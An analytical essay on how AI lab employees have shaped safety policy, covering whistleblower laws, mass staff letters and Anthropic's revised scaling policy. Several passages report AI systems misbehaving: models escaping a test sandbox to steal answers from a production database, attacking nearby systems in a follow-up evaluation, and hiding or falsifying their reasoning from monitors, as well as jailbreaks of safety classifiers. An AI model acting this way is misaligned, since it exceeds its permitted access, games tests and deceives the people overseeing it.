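Under the statute, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened. San Francisco Public Press reports, to the contrary, that most dangers become reportable only after someone has been hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents the statute lists do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered.

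An employee covered by the law can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on their response, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter. This comes close to the anonymous process that the Right to Warn signatories wanted, and it is compulsory. However, LawAI warns that companies may try to identify who made a report, which is easier when few people are allowed to make one.

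SB 53's rules of proof help employees considerably. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But the fines for retaliation are small, at no more than $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. A lawsuit could cost a company more, though commentators differ on how much. LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages, while Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the remedies ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation.

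Early drafts of the bill would have protected any employee, contractor or board member. The narrower wording appeared between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that companies had worried about bad publicity and losing trade secrets. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. Anthropic gave his office "technical assistance" and backed the bill, while trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It isn't clear from this evidence who asked for the narrower definition.

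New York's RAISE Act instead relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can qualify as such a danger.

### Proposals in Washington and law in Europe

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report violations of the law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, such as those Saunders had described at OpenAI. The bill has no 50-person threshold. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according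 to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

Staff can take fairly direct credit for this bill. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, said the bill was needed because of the companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which Kokotajlo and the whistleblowers had exposed. But the bill had not left committee by June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The full Senate still had to act, and a proposed amendment may never get a vote.

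The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, relatives who might suffer retaliation, and people who go public when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. That last provision makes it the closest match to the Right to Warn signatories' boldest demand. The report must still concern a breach of EU law, though the AI Act covers a wide range of harms, from manipulation and biased hiring tools to the gravest risks from the most capable models. But few of the people in this history work in the EU. Even Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British law, which does protect reports of danger to anyone's health or safety.

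| Law | Status | Dangers staff can report if no law has been broken | Protection for going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, from covered employees only | No |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Not in general |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not enacted by mid-October 2026 | Substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security; security lapses | Not its purpose; it covers reports to government and employers |
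| EU directive and AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | None in general | Yes, in limited cases |

### Why companies gave way on speech

Staff won more on the right to speak than on the content of the frameworks. The public resignations didn't lead to any tighter thresholds, but OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week of the terms becoming public. The changes closely matched what staff wanted, and Altman's embarrassment and the senators' explanations are both evidence that the changes were a response to what former employees had revealed.

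Cost probably explains much of the difference. Releasing former employees from a promise not to criticise costs a company little unless they have something damaging to say, while a stricter threshold can delay a product worth billions. Even someone who thought the talk of extinction was nonsense could also object to the exit papers, in which a company threatened to take back pay that people had earned.

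Staff culture may also have influenced lawmakers. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, attributes the whistleblower provisions in so many AI laws to the idea on which the leading companies were founded, that their work might be catastrophic, and to the spread of that idea into employee culture and activism. This is plausible, but lawmakers had long included such provisions in other laws. Congress added whistleblower protections after Enron collapsed and again after the 2008 financial crisis.

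The protection staff have won also mostly covers expressing opinions. An employee can now call her company reckless with much less risk to her savings, but she has nearly the same protection as in 2024 if she publishes the test result that convinced her.

### Does the law favour complaints about catastrophe?

Whistleblower protection for employees of a large AI company in California depends on what they report. If one employee finds that a hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race, the state's ordinary whistleblower law protects her report because that discrimination is illegal. If another tests models for help with chemical weapons and finds a serious danger, SB 53 protects him even if the company has broken no law. If a third believes that a lawful chatbot feature will harm some teenagers, but can't point to a single incident that would hurt more than 50 people, she may have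 no protection in California, though she might well have some in New York.

SB 53 disadvantages staff who are worried about something lawful that falls short of catastrophe. They have a reason to keep quiet, or to exaggerate their concern until it sounds like a catastrophic risk. Staff worried about many other present harms, including discrimination and copyright infringement, don't face the same disadvantage because those harms are already illegal.

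There is little sign so far that SB 53 has changed what staff complain about. They were warning about extinction well before the law existed, for reasons that have more to do with who works at these companies than with employment law. The best-known complaints of 2026 appeared in posts and essays, which SB 53 doesn't protect, so the people who wrote them can hardly have chosen their subject to gain its protection.

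SB 53 may affect which complaints officials notice. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports that covered employees make under the law's whistleblower chapter. The summary will include warnings about catastrophic risk and reports that companies have breached their duties under SB 53, but not complaints about other matters, such as teenagers' use of chatbots.

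## When executives sign the staff's letter, who is pressing whom?

An employee who criticises her company on her own can lose her job. Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer, and safer still if their managers sign too. But if managers have signed the letter, it may not put any pressure on them.

Two mass letters raise this question. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing companies, including several of their leaders, asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down.

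### The letter that brought Altman back

Four directors voted to remove Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them and told employees little else over the weekend. By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Within a day or so, more than 700 of roughly 770 had signed. The signers threatened to join a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were to lead.

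Executives also signed. Murati's name came first, although the board had made her interim chief executive on the Friday. It replaced her on the Sunday. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman but now signed a demand for his own resignation as a director.

Safety staff largely took Altman's side. Leike, who left OpenAI over safety six months later, publicly called on the board to resign. Madry, whose Preparedness team was then working on OpenAI's framework, quit on the night of the firing and returned when Altman did.

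Reports at the time gave several motives for signing. Many employees were loyal to Altman and to one another. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ruined the sale. The signatories also distrusted the board, calling the directors incompetent and accusing them of telling executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

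Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that fear was another motive. She said employees had heard that the company would end unless Altman returned, and that some were scared to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was a party to the dispute, but employees also told Business Insider that colleagues had pressured them to sign, and that nobody really wanted to work for Microsoft. Nobody can tell from the list of names alone which of these motives mattered most.

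The directors gave way in about a day and a half. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, although the signatories had wanted the whole board to resign. The departing directors also got concessions. Altman had to accept an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

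Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter was not the only cause. It was probably the most important one, because the directors could still have had a company after defying investors, but not after losing its employees. In Belfield's terms, the staff had about as much bargaining power as workers ever get, since they could quit together and Microsoft had offered to match their pay if they did.

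The signatories didn't use this power to shape safety policy. They asked for nothing about tests or thresholds, and if anything they made a future framework harder to enforce. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published a month later let the board reverse management's decisions. But any director considering overruling Altman now knew how staff had reacted when the board last acted against him, and that blocking a release might cost those same people a lot of money. The board's power is therefore weaker than the written framework suggests, though I don't think it is worthless.

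### A single request

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together did not exist.

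*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would presumably include ways to check that a competitor, or China, had slowed down.

The signatories didn't ask any company to act alone, and they didn't ask for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that they did not want a pause and that the companies wanted the option of one later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026). By contrast, the 13 people behind the 2024 Right to Warn letter made four demands of their employers. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits on military use. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios,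 2026) pointed out that this could put pressure on their own companies.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, went through the July text clause by clause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by thezvi supporting the letter, reprints his criticism. Soares welcomed the plain admission that automated research could get out of control. He disliked the phrase about realising AI's potential because that potential includes wiping people out, and he doubted that "security measures" could contain a self-improving system. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control.

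thezvi agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. That is probably right. The signatories certainly didn't agree on much beyond the request, as The Decoder noted from the comments they left. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague of his said he was not in favour of stopping and would fight to make sure that a pause didn't last forever.

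### Who signed

The organisers were two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 53 in California. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 were at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies such as Thinking Machines. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Willison quoted it.

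These are large numbers for a public letter, but a small part of the workforce. thezvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the first evening's count by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn figures are rough, and the share among researchers must have been higher, since many signatories have technical jobs. Still, the share of OpenAI's staff who signed a letter fell from more than 90% in 2023 to about 3% in 2026.

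The share of well-known people was much higher. Among the signatories were:

- at Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders Kaplan, Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah;
- at OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen;
- at Google DeepMind, co-founder Shane Legg, chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Dragan, who had helped introduce its framework;
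- at Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research.

Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Sutskever signed as head of his new company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike and Hubinger signed while working at Anthropic, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

By the definition used so far, Amodei's signature can't be staff pressure on Anthropic, because he sets its policy. Pachocki and Chen have a large say over what OpenAI trains. An engineer without that authority could be applying pressure by signing, but only if her leaders needed persuading.

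### Were staff moving their leaders?

The first reason to think staff pressed the executives is that two outside groups organised the letter, and hundreds of people without authority signed it before OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed it. Notebookcheck reports that the two companies backed the statement only after it had gone live. An executive who might have hesitated to call for a slowdown alone could see that hundreds of colleagues and some competitors were also calling for one.

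The anonymous signatures also fit this reading. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, including at least one at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed under his own. People don't usually hide their support for something their boss has asked them to support. The anonymous signatories may have been hiding from someone else, though, such as the public, a future employer or an immigration officer.

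Company leaders had publicly backed international coordination on slowing or pausing AI before the staff letter appeared. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The following week Altman and Pachocki published a memo proposing an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The staff letter came seven weeks after Anthropic's statement and asked for less than either company had already proposed, so it can't have caused those proposals. Employees may have argued for them in private before June, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

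Unlike the signatories at the other companies, the 62 people who signed at Meta were contradicting their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day the letter came out, he told the New York Times that other companies' talk was overwhelmingly full of doom, and that tightly controlling AI would mean abandoning "our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described the split between him and his chief scientist as the clearest inside any company. Meta's signatories are the letter's best example of staff pressure, but they were the smallest of the four groups, and there is no sign that Zuckerberg changed his mind.

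### Or were companies lobbying through their staff?

The best evidence for this view comes from Altman, who told reporters at the Capitol on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. Soares had already guessed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording.

The request suited the companies too. The government had been restricting their products with little warning. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reports, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company in that position has reason to want settled rules that also bind its competitors. The letter's request began with a mention of work already under way on monitoring model releases, which thezvi took as an attempt to win over the White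 House by building on its existing policy.

A petition from employees is also more persuasive than a press release. Lawmakers expect a chief executive to defend his company's interests, and they're less likely to suspect a thousand engineers of doing so. One commenter on thezvi's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, wrote that letters like this give them cover to act.

Some critics thought large companies were trying to hinder smaller rivals, though The Next Web noted that nobody had proved this motive. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained that the people in charge of these companies could just stop.

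Signatories could answer Sinofsky by pointing to the letter, where they wrote that no company could safely slow down alone. Many of them surely believed it, but signing could still help their companies justify weaker frameworks. Both companies had already loosened their frameworks to allow for less careful competitors, and a statement that only governments can solve the problem makes those changes look more reasonable.

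I wouldn't read too much into Altman's remark, though. "Helped shape" could mean anything from OpenAI's lawyers changing two words to its policy staff writing the first draft, and Altman had good reason to associate himself with a popular letter. If management had run the campaign, I would also expect a company that can email 10,000 employees to get more than 350 signatures.

### What would settle it

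Drafts of the letter would be the most useful evidence. If an early version asked companies to commit to something and that demand disappeared after OpenAI's comments, the leaders weakened their staff's letter. If the request came from a company's policy team and the nonprofits collected signatures for it, the lobbying interpretation would be right. Before the letter was published, Bloomberg reported that it was circulating, so people outside the organising groups saw at least one draft, but the public record doesn't show who changed what.

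It would also help to know how people came to sign, because a message from a colleague differs from a request by the manager who decides your pay. The organisers took an interest in how the list looked. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon said that he had signed under his real name and that the organisers thought his pseudonym would be cooler. No comparable account has come out about managers asking staff to sign.

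The companies' later conduct is easier to observe. You would expect a company that had used its staff for lobbying to accept the endorsement and carry on as before. If staff had changed the company's position, you would expect it to take on some burden it had previously refused. Schulman wrote next to his signature that he would like to see companies start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, which gave employees a standard to apply. Amodei's promise in September to let in outside evaluators partly meets that standard, but he had signed the letter himself, so it is unlikely to have changed his mind.

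My best guess is that leaders and many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had come to the same worry at about the same time and signed a joint statement for other people to read, so neither reading is right for those companies. Schulman said in his comment that he signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone believes something and knows that the others believe it too. An engineer at Google who favours a slowdown is in a stronger position once she sees the names of hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI who might accept one. This kind of coordination could matter a great deal, but it isn't staff pressure on an employer.

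The commenters under thezvi's post disagreed about whether that was worth much. One said the OpenAI staff's revolt in 2023 worked because it was aimed at the people in charge, whereas the 2026 signatories resembled the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons and had little influence on policy. The comparison is partly fair, since the 2026 signatories, unlike those of 2023, made no threat, and the US government doesn't depend on their labour as OpenAI's directors did.

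### The breach a week earlier

On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during a security test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into attacks. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, escaped their closed test environment and stole the test's answers from Hugging Face's production database. According to Axios, the company Modal Labs was also a victim.

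OpenAI (2026) said in its disclosure, a week before its employees' letter appeared, that it was already imposing strict security controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August it explained that it had stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and had then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. By 29 July thezvi was citing a podcast in which Altman said that OpenAI had partly halted. The letter was only a day old then, and even if the pause had begun that morning, the breach gave Altman an obvious reason for it. He had called it the first he'd experienced viscerally.

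| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Restricted research runs and paused some training for two weeks | The breach |
| 28 July | Endorsed the staff letter | A possible future need to slow AI down |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra's test results |
| 18 August | Announced a change to the Preparedness Framework, with its largest planned training run on hold | The breach, Astra and rapid internal progress |
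| 28 August | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Safeguards were sufficient |

The measures also suggest that OpenAI was responding to the breach, since no one could have guessed them from the staff letter alone. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from the rest of its network, and it extended monitoring to training and testing that it had not covered before. It then built a new evaluation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of the tests, while OpenAI reported that Astra never did.

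The signatories had written that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI briefly slowed some of its work without an international effort or any new tools from Washington. It had just suffered an embarrassing breach, but the slowdown is also awkward for anyone who credits the letter.

### Astra, and a comparison with Anthropic

Astra had no part in the breach, and its delay can be explained by the framework's rule for Critical models, which predates both the breach and the letter. OpenAI said the tests that triggered the rule on 7 August had taken place over the previous few days. Even if no employee had signed the letter in July, the same results should have triggered the rule in August.

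Managers still had to apply the rule, and people who had recently been through the breach may have been quicker to conclude that the rule covered Astra. A source told Axios that the breach had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios there was a lot of concern among researchers because the problem was more widespread and went back further than they had first thought.

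Worried researchers can put pressure on a company without a letter. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. If he is right, the threat of resignations put some pressure on the company, which the letter's signatories never tried to do. But this is an outsider's opinion, and OpenAI had such strong reasons of its own to pause that fear of losing staff may have made no difference.

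Anthropic provides a rough comparison. The share of its employees who signed was about three times OpenAI's, and its chief executive signed too. If signatures had driven the August slowdown, Anthropic should have been the first to slow. Instead it said on 14 August, in a 186-page report, that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Four days later, OpenAI set out its own pauses. Anthropic's models had also entered real systems during tests, but only because someone had given them internet access by mistake, so the company may have thought it had less to fix. The share of employees who signed doesn't predict what the two companies did that month, but the seriousness of each company's security failure predicts it rather better.

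### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

The letter is slightly more likely to have influenced OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework, which came three weeks after the letter was published. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it needed to go beyond the existing framework. It promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to involve outside organisations. That would be a considerable change to a policy built around testing, because the breach happened during a test in which some safeguards had been deliberately switched off.

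OpenAI attributed its new measures to the breach and Astra, and did not mention the letter. It also told reporters that the measures were part of a wider tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated back to 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when the company wrote them. The framework therefore needed rewriting even without the letter.

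Pachocki is a stronger link between the two events than the documents are. He signed the letter, and he spoke at the August briefing about an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. But he had also co-written the June memo. His involvement in all three is evidence that his view stayed the same, not that his employees changed it.

The letter may have changed how companies talked. Axios observed in August that all the leading ones had settled on the milder word "pacing". It also described the companies as having joined forces to sign, although the signatories were individual employees. OpenAI used the word in the title of its August announcement, and Amodei took almost the whole phrase for his September essay. A shared, inoffensive word makes it easier for competitors to discuss a slowdown and for politicians to ask about one, but it doesn't affect where a company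 sets a threshold.

Employees could have more influence over the new framework by helping to write it, as they did with the first one. It isn't clear who will write it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company released Astra under the old framework. Its safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November, listed in *Safety*, include a revised guide to how its models should behave and a new system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework.

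## Do staff hold a company to its framework once it exists?

A safety researcher who asks a product team for a filter that will annoy customers has a weak case if she can cite only her own worry. Her case is stronger if the company has publicly committed to having such a filter, because she can cite that commitment, and a manager who refuses has to explain why.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the fullest inside account of how this works. He published it on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic replaced its RSP with a looser one. He had led the rewrite, so he had a reason to criticize the old policy, which makes the successes he credits to it more credible than they would be in a company announcement.

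### What the RSP got people to do

The original RSP grouped Anthropic's safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to make its models hard to steal and hard to jailbreak, meaning hard to trick into helping a novice make certain weapons. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

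Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of AI filters that block help with weapons. Karnofsky says researchers made them a priority largely because of pressure from the RSP. Engineers then had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

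The people responsible for these steps worked in different departments and had their own bosses, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the RSP, only some of them would have made jailbreaks a priority, and the protection would have been weak because many things have to go right. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that could affect the goal, and met regularly with people in many departments. Karnofsky reported to the officer and advised teams on what the policy required of them.

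The officer has the power to decide, so this isn't staff pressure, but it meant safety researchers no longer had to win the same argument in every department.

Written reports also helped staff hold Anthropic to its framework. The company wrote one for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when someone has proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Even a junior employee can say this without much courage.

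Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He concedes that the researchers who built the classifiers might have done something more useful, and that his readers worry more about other dangers than about novices with chemical or biological weapons. He values the work partly as practice for defending against worse misuse.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted in the comments that there was much to celebrate. He thought anyone could jailbreak any current model with about ten hours of effort. Another commenter objected that his example involved a chemical weapon, while the protections Anthropic had announced covered only biological ones. One of the testers behind the example confirmed this, but added that his team had later found a way past the biology filters too, with about 40 hours of work. Anthropic fixed the flaw after the team reported it. So the RSP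 produced a real obstacle, though a skilled team got past it at least once.

### A mixed effect on security

The RSP also prompted a company-wide effort to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expanded its security work and focused particularly on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, because weights are very large files that would take a thief a long time to copy over a slow connection. Karnofsky calls these limits a reasonable bet.

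Karnofsky worries, however, that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to try to stop even its own technically skilled employees from stealing weights they had permission to use, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met that easier requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

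This example of staff leverage is less flattering, because employees could get money and attention for whatever the policy named, whether or not that was the best use of them. Karnofsky helped put the security of model weights near the top of the agenda in 2023, and he takes some of the blame.

### The level nobody could reach

The policy worked worst for dangers that had not yet arrived. People at Anthropic generally understood the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against government-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He cites a RAND report on securing model weights, which concluded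 that the highest security level it described was not yet possible.

Staff had few good ways to work toward a target this distant. Karnofsky says they could either attempt long shots, which would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would move.

It also put pressure on the people doing the tests. If they concluded that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the RSP would require Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the abilities in question, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

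Safety staff's findings matter more when a pause depends on them, which also gives everyone else at the company more reason to want a particular answer. This is a serious problem for the idea that a pause commitment strengthens safety staff. Without the commitment, an honest finding of danger disrupts the company less, though it may also have less effect.

### A safety advocate argues for a looser policy

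Karnofsky began pushing to replace the policy in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. The biggest change in his version was dropping the pause commitment.

Karnofsky mainly argues that people at work are most motivated by a target that is ambitious but achievable, as a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record. The 2023 policy instead based its goals on what would make the risk low, which could produce goals nobody knew how to meet. He feared that staff would then follow only the letter of the rules, resent safety work in general, or spend time on compliance that they needed for more important work.

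He also thinks a pause by one company would accomplish little. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and politicians would probably see a false alarm. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe but also can't convince anyone that they are dangerous. He gives the example of ASL-3, where nine months after activating it, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

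The new policy separates three things that the old one combined. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should have. It also publishes Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are, and a Roadmap of its own safety goals. Missing a goal doesn't oblige it to stop training. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will be enough to keep people working towards the goals, but he admits that this is an open question and that staff debated it a good deal.

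The company gave more weight to outside conditions in explaining the change. In its announcement, it credited the old RSP with improving safeguards and encouraging competitors to write frameworks. It also said that the policy had failed to produce agreement about how dangerous models were, and that governments had been slow to act. Karnofsky shares this disappointment but thinks it was not new by 2026. He sees the revision mainly as a way to fix design flaws, and acknowledges that his explanation differs from the leadership's.

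It is debatable whether this was staff pressure. Karnofsky could not change the RSP himself, and he describes a long, effortful campaign to persuade people who could. But he was writing the new text as part of his job, and he is married to Anthropic's president, so he was better placed than almost any other employee to get a hearing. Even so, his is the best-documented case of an employee with safety as his main concern changing a framework from inside, and the change removed the framework's strongest promise.

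The change also suited the company, because keeping the promise was likely to become expensive within a couple of years. Karnofsky may have been sincere, and even right, but his argument could still have prevailed because it would save the company a great deal of money. A year of arguing for a stricter promise might not have succeeded.

### Had Anthropic broken its word?

Habryka thought the company had. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some told him at events that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from government-backed hackers. He says nearly all of them dismissed his view when he replied that such protection was unachievable and that the company would change the rule before having to meet it.

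Hubinger, one of those employees, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear in the text. He replied to Habryka that he had been describing what the policy said, not claiming that it would never change. He added that his case for these policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

Habryka answered with an analogy. Suppose a website assures a worried user that it is committed to never sharing private messages, then uses a clause that lets it rewrite its privacy policy, and shares them. The user would feel cheated, even if the website had described its policy accurately at the time.

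The RSP's text supports Anthropic, since the company had always reserved the right to revise it, but what employees told people outside the company supports Habryka. He didn't think Anthropic should have kept a promise it couldn't fulfil, but he objected that its staff had been answering critics with that promise for years. He exempted Karnofsky, whose statements he found consistent over the years.

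Employees who had vouched for the pause commitment had the most personal reason to defend it, but the staff who commented publicly mostly supported dropping it. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said it was sad that the company had misjudged how politics would develop, but thought the new commitments still had some force because they let outsiders see more. Employees who disagreed may have argued their case internally without success, or kept quiet to avoid embarrassing colleagues.

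Anthropic has found the policy much easier to revise since version 3.0. It issued three revisions in the 29 months before that version and four in the four and a half months after it.

Habryka's larger conclusion, that promises of the form "if a model can do this, then we will stop" were dead, was premature. Six months later OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of such a threshold, though it released the model within a month. Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and his prediction has held up better so far.

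### OpenAI's exception for careless competitors

OpenAI loosened its own promises in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did, by adding an exception for when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use it, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic's old RSP already had a similar exception, which let the company lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 went further than either exception because it removed the general promise to pause, rather than excusing Anthropic from it when a competitor was careless. Anthropic put what remained of the promise into an appendix on commitments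 related to competitors, which Karnofsky describes as a signal of intentions with modest effects either way.

Karnofsky defended Anthropic's change at length under his own name. No OpenAI employee has published a comparable account of the 2025 revision, so the motives for it are harder to judge. It may have come from executives worried about losing customers, from safety staff who had reached Karnofsky's conclusions a year earlier, or from both. OpenAI didn't use the exception to justify releasing Astra.

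### Staff doubts in November 2026

By late 2026 the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had moved on to whether they should release their best models at all. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer believed this could be done safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who told her that the strongest internal models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning from human monitors or gave them a false version of it.

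The employees did not agree on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted to keep the most powerful models for use inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew the models well feared that the companies would put profit first.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

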